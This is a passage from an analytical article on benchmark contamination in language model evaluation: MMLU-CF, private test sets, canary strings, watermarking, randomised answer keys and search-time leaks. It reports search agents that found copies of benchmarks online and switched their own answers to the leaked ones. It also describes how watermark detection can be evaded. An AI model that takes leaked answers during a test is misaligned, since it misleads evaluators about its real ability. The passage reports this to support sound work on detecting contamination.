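1. GPT-4o rewords the question. "What is the rule h\*x = x\*h called?" became "What is the term for the rule h\*x = x\*h?"
2. A program shuffles the options, leaving a final "None of the above" or "All of the above" in place.
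3. With a probability of 50%, the program replaces one option with "None of the other choices". If it replaces the correct option, the new one becomes correct. It skips questions that already end in "None of the above" or "All of the above".

The finished benchmark has 20,000 questions in 14 fields, and half of the questions are public. Developers who want a score on the private half provide the name of an open model or access to a commercial one, and Zhao and colleagues run the test.

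### Why GPT-4o scored lower on MMLU-CF

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on MMLU-CF's closed half. Zhao and colleagues' breakdown shows that most of this 14.6-point difference has possible causes other than contamination.

| GPT-4o | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Reworded, options shuffled | 85.0 | 77.9 |
| All three rules | 79.8 | 73.4 |

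(Percentage correct, with five solved examples in the prompt.)

Of the 14.6-point difference, 8.2 points were there before any rewriting, when the two tests differed only in their questions. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions for MMLU-CF. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that nearly a third of MMLU's questions had a difficulty rating below 4, and that this was one reason models scored so high on it. The mix of subjects also differs. Computer science is the largest field in MMLU-CF, and GPT-4o scored only 55.5% in that field.

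The third rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by another 4.5 points. It replaces the correct option in at most about one question in eight. If the whole loss came from those questions, accuracy on them fell by at least 36 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes the questions harder.

Rewording and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on MMLU-CF. The extra drop on MMLU was therefore 1.1 points for GPT-4o, compared with 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. This extra drop is a much better candidate for the effect of memory than 14.6 points, but it is still rough because rewording has the problems described in the previous section.

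Zhao and colleagues also suggest that contamination may explain a difference in how far models moved in the rankings. Among models that moved at least three places, those that fell dropped 5.14 places on average and those that rose gained 3.78. But seven models fell, by 36 places in total, and nine rose, by 34. When one model drops several places, each model that overtakes it gains only one, so a few large falls would produce many small rises whatever their cause. The MMLU scores also come from different procedures. Llama-3.1-70B reasoned before answering on MMLU but not on MMLU-CF, which exaggerates its 17.3-point fall in score.

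Qwen2-72B's score fell the most, by 18.6 points. The model also had the highest flag rate on MMLU in Ni and colleagues' option-order test, and it did far better than chance in Cao and colleagues' options-only test. None of these results is convincing alone, but together they make it fairly likely that Qwen2-72B had memorised some of MMLU.

### What the gap between the two halves shows

Zhao and colleagues compared models' scores on the two halves of MMLU-CF before publishing the validation questions. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both. Across the 50 models in their table, the largest gap was 1.5 points, and two gaps exceeded the 95% threshold, about as many as expected by chance. Both of those models scored higher on the closed half.

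These figures are a baseline for later models. On average, the 50 models scored about 0.3 points higher on the closed half, which is probably very slightly easier. A later model that scores two points higher on the public half would therefore be suspect.

The gap between the two halves can reveal training on the published validation file, or on text copied from it, but not contamination that both halves share. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the small gaps as a demonstration that current models have no contamination on the validation set. The original questions came from public web pages, and a random division would put about the same share of familiar questions in each half. If a model with a true accuracy of 70% had memorised 10% of the originals well enough to answer the rewritten versions correctly, it would gain three points on both halves and the gap would stay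 at zero.

### Other comparisons between public and private questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, some multiple-choice and some with short exact answers. It published 2,500 questions and kept a private test set to check whether models had overfitted, learning the public questions instead of the general ability. If the private set had 500 questions, for example, a model scoring around 50% would need a gap of about 4.8 points between its public and private scores to exceed what chance would likely produce.

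Results from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use outside software, show why a baseline matters. The test has 500 public and 500 private tasks, and every model except Kimi K2.5 scored higher on the public ones. The gaps ran from −0.8 to +9.6 points, averaging 8.4 for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. Because nearly every model shares the gap, the public tasks may simply be easier. That explanation fits the differences between companies less well, but few models were tested, and *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason for further checks, not as evidence of contamination.

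*GIM* (2026) reports much closer agreement. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from public and private tasks, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as better on the public tasks. Estimates of this kind usually adjust for question difficulty, so an advantage shared by every model could simply make the public tasks look easier.

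The whole MMLU test is public, so it has no private part to compare. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) describes how to create one afterwards. The method is to write new questions to match a public benchmark, test statistically whether anyone could tell the two sets apart, and then compare models' scores on them. The paper applies this to the part of TruthfulQA that covers misconceptions. Of the 20 models tested, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The similarity check makes this better evidence than the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-CF. Doing the same for MMLU's 57 subjects would take far more work.

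### A private entrance exam from Spain

*Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) compared MMLU with an entirely private exam. The researchers took 1,003 questions in 11 subjects from the entrance exams that UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, sets for applicants over 25. UNED does not normally release the answers. Professional translators put the questions into English, and the researchers tested 12 models on them and on 2,822 MMLU questions of similar level and subject.

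Some UNED questions have three options and others four, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{C/N - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}$$

*C* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *M* the number of options. Random guessing gives a score of zero on average, and 70% accuracy on four-option questions gives a score of 0.60.

| Model | UNED exam in English | MMLU questions |
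|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.13 |

(Cohen's kappa for seven of the 12 models.)

The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, and the rankings were almost identical. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that contamination may raise all models' scores by similar amounts. If so, MMLU scores would overstate how much models know but still rank them correctly. They also acknowledge that the private exam may have leaked indirectly. Questions may recur from year to year, and web searches occasionally turned up PDFs of the exams with the right answers marked in pen.

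The correlation is good evidence that contamination had not seriously distorted the rankings, but it provides little information about any single model. The 12 models range from very weak to very strong, and these large differences mostly determine the correlation. If Mixtral-8x7B had scored 7.5 points higher on the MMLU questions, the correlation would have fallen only from 0.977 to 0.967.

The results are also consistent with stronger models having gained more from contamination. Claude 3 Opus did equally well on both tests, while Llama-2-7B did much worse on MMLU, so the gap between strong and weak models is wider on the public test. Contamination could cause this, since larger models memorise more, but the MMLU questions might simply separate strong models from weak ones better.

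### Contamination that secrecy does not prevent

A private test can still reward memory if its makers took the material from public sources. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that holding questions back prevents only direct contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions reach the training data. They describe four other routes by which a model can gain:

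- The training data includes the documents from which someone wrote the questions.
- The model trained on text from after an event that the question asks it to predict.
- The questions are new but follow a pattern that is very common in the training data.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

How well privacy protects exam questions depends mostly on whether their source documents were public. The closed half of MMLU-CF consists of rewritten public questions, so a model may have seen the originals even if the file never leaks. The UNED exam is better protected because most of its answers were never public.

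### Faulty questions that outsiders cannot find

If a test is private, only its holders can correct it. MMLU's test split is public, so Gema and colleagues could have experts check questions from every subject for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. They released the checked questions as MMLU-Redux.

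MMLU-CF probably has similar faults. Zhao and colleagues print 42 sample questions from the validation half, and some are plainly wrong. One asks for the advantages of electron beam welding and offers absence of porosity, clean welds, less distortion and "All of these", but the answer key gives clean welds. Another asks what functions a diode can perform and marks "Demodulator" as correct, although "Rectifier", a standard use of a diode, is also an option. A model may lose marks on both for a correct answer.

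Readers can find these two because they are in the public half. Since Zhao and colleagues divided the questions at random, an error rate from the public half is also a good estimate for the closed half, but it can't be used to identify which closed questions to remove. *Humanity's Last Exam* has the same limitation. Its makers invited corrections to the dataset after release, but outsiders could check only the public questions.

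### Trusting whoever holds the test

Whoever keeps a test private can still share it selectively. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also said that it was withholding a further set from OpenAI.

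The dispute did not show that OpenAI had trained on FrontierMath, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI's competitors also did not have the same access, whereas a public test gives every developer the same opportunity to train on the questions.

### Questions that companies see during testing

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers for *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models in roughly a year. Much of this happened through the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on conversations.

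Private benchmarks face the same problem. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested four commercial models on the UNED exam, so the companies that run those models received its questions. Zhao and colleagues left out the options and answers when they asked GPT-4o to rate difficulty, to avoid a leak. But they then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude check the questions with their options, and had GPT-4o reword them.

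Testers do not normally send the correct answers, but a company with a strong model can produce most of them itself, as it can with C-Eval's withheld answers. Testers who ask a company's model to grade written answers against the official ones also give the company the answer key.

### Audits, contracts and secure computing

Test holders can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. An independent auditor can inspect the private questions under a confidentiality agreement and report the error rate, or check that no developer has had special access. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, includes methods for auditing a dataset that stays secret, but notes in its limitations section that an audit may miss problems. A few auditors will also find fewer faults than the thousands of people who use a public test.

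A tester of a commercial model can ask the company to agree not to store the questions or train on them. Such an agreement guards against accidental contamination if the company's systems follow it. It offers much less protection against a company that intends to cheat, because the tester can't inspect those systems.

*TRUCE* also describes technical ways to avoid relying on a promise. In confidential computing, the developer sends an encrypted model and the test holder sends encrypted questions to a processor, which decrypts both in a protected area, runs the test and releases only the result. Neither side sees what the other sent, but both still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Cryptographic protocols can remove that need by letting the two sides compute the result together without revealing their data to each other, but they require far more computation, a serious obstacle for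 large models. Neither method helps if the questions were already in the model's training data.

### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document advises outside evaluators to consider contamination when choosing a benchmark, and notes that keeping the questions, the answers or both private reduces the risk.

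The guidance also recommends a private reserve because evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If they do this on the questions they later report, the score will be too high even if the model has never seen the test. The Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, then splitting the rest into 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score only. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300 for the final score, and a score of 70% on 250 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and with a large benchmark the tuning set can be a much smaller share.

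In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing. In separate advice on cheating in evaluations, NIST suggests that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks, so that others can check for problems while the rest of the test stays private.

In July, NIST (2026) also set out a programme for private testing, in which developers volunteer their models to be tested on data that stays inside a closed environment. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will publish the results and protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. A public agency with no model to sell may be easier to trust than a company or a group that a company funds. But the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, with language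 tasks planned for later, so the programme does not yet offer a private alternative to MMLU.

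## Canary strings and other ways to mark or protect published questions

Benchmark makers who want outsiders to check their questions have to publish them. They can still mark the files so that developers can filter them out of training data or testers can detect models trained on them. They can also publish the questions in a form that crawlers can't read.

### How a canary string works

The makers of BIG-bench, a set of language tasks that partly leaked into GPT-4's training data, introduced the canary string to benchmarks in 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes it as a globally unique identifier (GUID) that appears in every task. The makers asked developers to remove any document containing the string from their training data. Developers can find these documents with one exact search, without knowing the questions.

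The string also allows a later check, because if a model can write it out, some text containing it was in the training data. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, recommends putting an identifier in the evaluation code and every public data file for both purposes.

A model can't plausibly guess the string. A standard random GUID has 32 hexadecimal digits, which hold 122 random bits, so the number of possible strings is

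$$2^{122} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{36}$$

A model that made a trillion different guesses would have about two chances in 10²⁵ of including the right string. The chance of guessing just the first eight digits is one in four billion. Unlike a hidden answer option, a random string offers no clues. The tester has to turn off web search, since the string is easy to look up.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can look for weaker signs of memorization by comparing the log-probability of the real canary string with those of 999 random strings in the same format. The real string would rank highest by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

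A model that reproduces BIG-bench's canary string may have learned it from a text that contains no test questions. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks built their own canaries by extending BIG-bench's, so that developers who filtered only for the original would drop their files too. The string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and a model could have learned it from any of these sources. Failure to reproduce the string is also weak evidence that a model has not seen the questions, because it may have forgotten the string or trained on copies without it.

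### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, among the models that have reproduced the string. Models were therefore still learning the string years after canary filtering came into use.

The evidence that the tasks themselves leaked is strongest for GPT-4. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays the results of a test on 19 BIG-bench tasks, in which the base version of GPT-4 recalled large portions of the code for four, including one on simple arithmetic. This fits OpenAI's own report of the leak.

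Gemini might know the string because Google does not filter on canaries, according to Dave Orr, who has direct knowledge of Gemini's data filtering. He wrote in a discussion of the post that Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. Orr considers this the stronger method, though he would use both. The post's author considers it weaker because Google may overlook some benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the string, which is harder to explain because the author reads Anthropic's public statements as strongly implying that it filters on canaries.

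The two methods catch different documents, so Orr's preference for using both makes sense.

| Document | Canary filter | Search for question text |
|---|---|---|
| Original file with the string | Removed | Removed if the developer knows the benchmark |
| Exact copy without the string | Missed | Removed if the developer knows the benchmark |
| Post with the string that discusses reworded questions | Removed | Probably missed |
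| Page from the exam a question came from | Missed | Removed if the wording is close enough |
| Reworded copy without the string | Missed | Probably missed |

### How copies lose the string

A canary string works only while it stays with the questions. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found many benchmark copies on Hugging Face that lacked the original's canary. Some uploaders had removed it from the data for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

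People can also remove the string by accident. If it is in a note at the top of a file, a developer who splits the file into separate questions will leave it behind. If it has its own column in a table, anyone who exports only the question, options and answer will lose it. A string repeated inside every question would survive both, but testers would then have to strip it out before showing the questions to a model.

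For exam questions, the larger problem is that the source pages never had a canary string. A canary in MMLU's archive would not mark the copies on the practice sites where students collected the questions. Adding one to MMLU, C-Eval or CMMLU now would mark only future downloads.

### Encrypted files and restrictive licences

Canary strings work only if model developers filter for them. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, suggest a protection that requires nothing from developers, which is to publish the test in a password-protected archive with the password beside it. A person can open the file in seconds, but a crawler that collects text gets only encrypted data. The researchers warn against ordinary compression because some crawling systems unpack compressed files automatically.

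A published password would not stop cheats. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers sincerely want clean test data, so they aim only to prevent accidental collection. Encryption can also protect the development questions, which withholding test answers, as C-Eval does, cannot. This matters because people often use those questions instead of submitting to a leaderboard. For five datasets with leaderboards, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset and done this.

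They also recommend a licence with a "no derivatives" clause, which lets people share the encrypted archive but not adapted versions. They expect this to stop people from reposting the questions unencrypted, but it may not. Creative Commons licences generally don't treat a change of format as an adaptation, and decryption could count as a change of format. A benchmark maker could resolve this by explicitly forbidding plain-text copies.

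Jacovi and colleagues did not test how well encryption works in practice, but experience with gated benchmarks is discouraging. Hugging Face lets benchmark makers gate a dataset, so that users need permission to download it. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are both gated, yet Han and colleagues found ungated copies that other users had uploaded. A password would not have stopped those users, because they already had access to the questions.

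Encryption would have done little for MMLU. Jacovi and colleagues advise against using material that appears online with its solution. When questions do come from the web, they want benchmark makers to release the surrounding page so that others can check whether it gives away the answer, as it probably does for much of MMLU.

### Watermarks in reworded questions

A canary is easy to lose because it is separate from the question. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead put the mark in the question's wording. Before release, a language model rewords each question one token at a time. At each step, a program combines a secret key with the previous two tokens and uses the result to pick a random half of the vocabulary as "green". It then raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.

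A watermarked question still reads normally. For example, a science question about what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass becomes "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" In this version, 73% of the tokens are green, but a reader without the key can't tell which ones.

To test a model, the key holder runs the watermarked questions through it and records the token the model considers most likely at each position. A model that has never seen the watermarked text should choose green tokens about half the time, because the key has nothing to do with its training. If *s* of *N* choices are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is

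$$p = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{j=s}^{N}\binom{N}{j}$$

Even a slight preference for green tokens is detectable when *N* is large. In one experiment, 53% of about 47,000 choices were green. The standard error is 0.23 points, so the 3-point excess over 50% is 13 standard errors and *p* is about 10⁻³⁹. Because the key is random, natural option orders and predictable wording can't favour green tokens, which gives the test a baseline that most memory probes lack.

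Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens and put up to 16 copies of three watermarked benchmarks, including a set of 5,000 MMLU questions, in the training data.

| Copies in training | MMLU accuracy | MMLU *p*-value | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 0.13 | 29.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 35.7 | 0.000002 | 32.4 | 0.06 |
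| 8 | 40.8 | below 10⁻¹² | 39.3 | 0.00003 |
| 16 | 54.0 | below 10⁻¹² | 54.3 | below 10⁻¹² |

(Accuracy in percent. The paper gives the *p*-values as logarithms.)

On MMLU, the test detected a leak that raised scores by five points. Its result was inconclusive for a three-point gain on ARC-Challenge, which has about a fifth as many tokens to score. Smaller models needed more copies to gain the same number of points, but the *p*-values at a given gain were similar. The *p*-value therefore seems to depend on how much a leak raised the score, at least in these experiments, where the models had little further training that could make them forget the leaked material.

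The *p*-value is the probability of a green count at least this high if the model hasn't trained on the benchmark. Sander and colleagues instead describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model hasn't trained on the benchmark. The difference matters for borderline results. If someone tests 1,000 clean models, about one will have a *p*-value below 0.001.

The test works best when the watermark is strong and the rewording model and the suspect model share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If their tokenizers differ, the tester can score only the tokens they have in common. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method that also uses watermarked rewordings, reports that Sander and colleagues' test missed contamination at a moderate watermark strength with four copies of the questions. The *p*-values included 0.61 and 0.13. Sander and colleagues'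 own results in the table come from a stronger setting.

Rewording can also damage the questions. The Llama models scored about the same on the original and watermarked versions of most tests, but the smallest model's score on the MMLU questions rose from 38% to 42%. The same increase appeared when the questions were reworded without a watermark, so the rewording was responsible. An 8B model damaged a question about force and acceleration that a 70B model reworded correctly. Mathematics questions are especially difficult to watermark because there are few ways to rephrase them, which leaves little room for the mark.

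A developer who wants to cheat can avoid detection by rewording the questions again. Training only on the answers, with the questions as context, also works, because the model is never trained to predict the watermarked words. Developers often fine-tune models this way for ordinary reasons, so the test could miss an accidental leak during fine-tuning, when test questions have the most effect.

### Randomised answers

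Faulty questions limit the score a model should be able to reach on CMMLU without having seen the answer key. Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025 that benchmark makers create such a limit deliberately by giving a question more than one correct answer, picking one at random and publishing only that one as the key.

For example, the counting question could become "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? Add either 0 or 1 to your answer." If the options are 75, 76, 77 and 23, both 76 and 77 are correct. The maker tosses a coin to decide which of them goes in the key. A model that can count, however capable, will match the key half the time because the question contains no information about the toss, whereas a model that has memorised the key will match it every time.

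If every question has two correct answers and the published key lists one of them at random, a model that has not trained on the key has an expected score of at most 50%. On 1,000 questions the standard error at 50% is 1.6 points, so even if such a model always picked a correct answer, it would score above 52.6% only about one time in 20, and above 54.9% about one time in 1,000. A higher score is strong evidence that the model trained on the published key.

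A weaker model can hide more cheating below the ceiling. Suppose it would normally pick one of the two correct answers on a share *a* of the questions, and that it has memorised the key for a share *k*. Its expected score is

$$k + (1-k)\frac{a}{2}$$

To reach 52.6%, the model has to memorise about 14% of the key if *a* is 90%, or about 27% if *a* is 70%. A model that scores below the ceiling may therefore still have memorised part of the key.

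The method also makes scores less precise. A two-point difference in true accuracy produces only a one-point difference in score, and the coin tosses add noise. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, a tester would need about 11 times as many questions to measure that accuracy as precisely as without the method. Randomising only a fifth of the questions, and looking for scores above 50% on those, would lose less precision.

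Randomising MMLU's answers now would not help detect what models had already memorised. A model that had memorised the answer 76 from an old copy of the counting question would match the new key half the time, as often as a model that counted.

### Contamination-resistant datasets

Canaries, watermarks and randomised answers all leave readable questions on the web. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. Let *D* be the plain-text questions and φ a transformation of them. They call φ(*D*) contamination-resistant for a model *M* with parameters θ if it meets two conditions:

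- **Inference utility:** *M*(φ(*D*)) gives valid performance on the task.
- **Unlearnability:** training steps that use the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(M_\theta, \phi(D))$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, do not improve the model's generalised performance.

They add that recovering *D* from φ(*D*) should be impractical, that the model should give about the same output for both, and that testers should be able to convert φ(*D*) for use with other models.

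The second condition doesn't quite express the proposal's goal, which is to stop models from memorising a plain-text answer key. A model can do that without improving its generalised performance. The condition should be that training does not raise the model's score on *D*.

The proposed transformation uses the way a transformer, the design behind most language models, reads text. At each of its *L* layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, which it consults when it processes later tokens. Programs normally store these in a cache to avoid repeating the work. For a question of *t* tokens with the answer *Y*, Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish

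$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t}, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h_t^{(L-1)},\; Y\right)$$

The first part is the cache of keys *K* and values *V* for every layer, and *h* is the model's internal state for the last token just before the final layer. A model can write an answer from these numbers without receiving the question as text. Ordinary pretraining needs the text, because the model learns by predicting each token from those before it.

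This would probably stop accidental contamination, since a file of keys and values is useless to a crawler. It offers less protection against a developer who wants the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks can recover text from a cache, though these attacks work much less well on newer attention mechanisms than on an older type. A developer might also recover a question more simply, by loading the cache and instructing the model to repeat it. If a model can produce an answer from the cache, a developer can train it to make the published answer more likely.

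The cache is also specific to one model, so someone would have to translate it to test another. Al-Lawati and colleagues hope this is possible because research shows that different models develop similar internal representations. A poor translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge, which could be worse than the contamination the cache prevents.

Storage is a smaller problem. With Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, so MMLU's test split of roughly 1.4 million tokens would need about 700 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a compression method that keeps only 0.7% of the cache with a slight effect on performance, which would reduce this to about 5 gigabytes. They have not yet built or tested a benchmark in this form.

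### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can find a published answer while taking the test, even if none of the questions were in its training data. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. NIST points out that it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Standard MMLU tests give the model no web access, so the problem mainly affects agents that search the web before answering.

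Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
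| SimpleQA | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

(Percentage of questions contaminated.)

In some logs, the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and switched to it. Han and colleagues checked whether the contaminated questions were simply easier by running them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, but they made up only about 3% of the test, so the effect on the whole score would be around half a point.

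Agents can still use the rest of the web when one site is blocked. When the researchers limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, so the agents had been benefiting from later pages. Some of those pages may have discussed the questions, and others may have been legitimate new sources. The method could also miscount, because it identified Humanity's Last Exam by looking for "hle" in the web address, and those letters also occur in "athlete".

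Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the pages an agent retrieved gave away benchmark answers. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks, including 544 of the longer questions from MMLU's medical subjects. A second model judged each page and found answers given away for 7.7% of the MMLU questions and 24% of those in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

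On MMLU, the agent answered about 98% of the leaked questions correctly and about 94.5% of the others. Removing the leaked questions would lower its score by only about a quarter of a point on MMLU and by about 2.5 points on MedMCQA. Both figures assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4%, which seems too high. The figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which its searches returned no suspicious addresses. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its score. Many of the suspicious addresses were pages on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and the questions that led to them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

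Commercial agents varied widely in how often they visited pages containing both a question and its answer. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, Gemini Deep Research did so for 60, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu for none. Gemini's accuracy was 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. Valyu appears to search a restricted set of sources, and its rate rose to 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in one of those sources.

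Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filtering, including checks for exact test questions in the retrieved text. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest testing every agent on the same closed collection of documents. Both teams also want developers to publish their agents' search logs so others can look for leaks. Those logs can contain the questions and answers, so posting them in plain text gives crawlers another copy of the test.

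## Replacing the questions over time

Benchmark makers can also accept that published questions will leak and keep replacing them. They can test models on exams released after the models' training ended, draw a new sample from a large question bank for each round of testing, or have a program or language model rewrite the old questions.

| Source of questions | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| New exams | The model's training data ended before the exam, and the examiners did not reuse old questions |
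| New samples from a bank | The bank is secret, and questions from earlier rounds do not give away later ones |
| Rewritten questions | The new version tests the same thing, and memory of the original does not help |

### GPT-4 on old and new Gaokao papers

Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) collected 8,062 questions for *AGIEval* from official exams, including the Gaokao. They recorded the dates of the Gaokao questions, so they could identify those from 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. For five subjects, they compared GPT-4's accuracy on the 2022 questions with its accuracy on all the questions. Chinese, English and history had too few questions to include.

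Their full sets include the 2022 questions, which makes any difference look smaller. The table separates the two groups.

| Subject | Earlier papers | 2022 papers | Number of 2022 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 77.8 | 73.0 | 37 |
| Biology | 75.0 | 77.6 | 58 |
| Chemistry | 55.9 | 42.2 | 64 |
| Physics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 49.7 | 29.8 | 47 |
| Mathematics, fill in the blank | 19.4 | 4.0 | 25 |

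(GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The figures for earlier papers are calculated from the published totals.)

Zhong and colleagues describe the drop outside mathematics as minor and conclude that the benchmark is still useful. But the combined results show a clear difference. GPT-4 answered 116 of the 236 new questions correctly, compared with about 138 if it had matched its earlier accuracy in each subject. The shortfall of 9.4 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

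Nearly all of the drop in GPT-4's score on the 2022 questions comes from chemistry and mathematics. GPT-4 may have memorised some of the older questions in those subjects, or the 2022 papers may have been harder. If a later model whose training data included both groups also did worse on the 2022 questions, they were probably harder.

Programming problems provide better evidence of this kind. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) cites research on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where models did far worse on problems published after their training data ended. Among the older problems, models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Problems getting harder over time could explain the drop but not the link with GitHub, although the most copied problems may also have been easier.

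### A closed-book test on the 2024 Gaokao

*GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang et al., 2024) tested models on the June 2024 Gaokao. It limited the open models to those released before 6 June and added GPT-4o, released in May. The models answered whole exam papers, including essays and questions with images, and 54 experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing that a machine had produced them.

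| Model | English | Mathematics | Science total | Science total, other paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQX-20B | 138.5 | 74 | 468.5 | 462 |
| GPT-4o | 141.5 | 73 | 467 | 485.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 139 | 68 | 465 | 488 |
| GLM4-9B | 97 | 48 | 343 | 417.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 116.5 | 21 | 321 | 423 |

(English and mathematics are out of 150 and the totals out of 750. The first three columns are for the New Curriculum paper and the last is for National Paper A. Qwen2-72B and Mixtral received only the text of the questions.)

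The best models earned 62% to 65% of the marks on new questions, so they had real ability in these subjects. Their English scores are slightly inflated because every model received the full 30 marks for listening, even those that can't process sound.

The test does not show how much leaks had raised scores on older exams, because Lei and colleagues did not give the same models a comparable older paper. Their closest comparison uses WQX, a model they trained on 17.5 million exam questions. It scored 84.94% on GaokaoBench, a collection of earlier Gaokao questions, but earned about 72% of the single-answer multiple-choice marks on the New Curriculum papers in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The new papers had more images and a different mix of subjects, so memorization may account for little of that difference.

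A closed-book test also depends on accurate dates. Anyone can download an open model and check that its files predate the exam, but a company can update a hosted model such as GPT-4o at any time. Lei and colleagues list no release date for WQX.

In this study, the models' scores also depended surprisingly little on how hard a question was for people. Because this pattern appeared on questions that the models had probably never seen, it is weak evidence of leakage on other tests, although some researchers treat success on hard questions and failure on easy ones as a sign of leakage.

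### New questions that are not unseen

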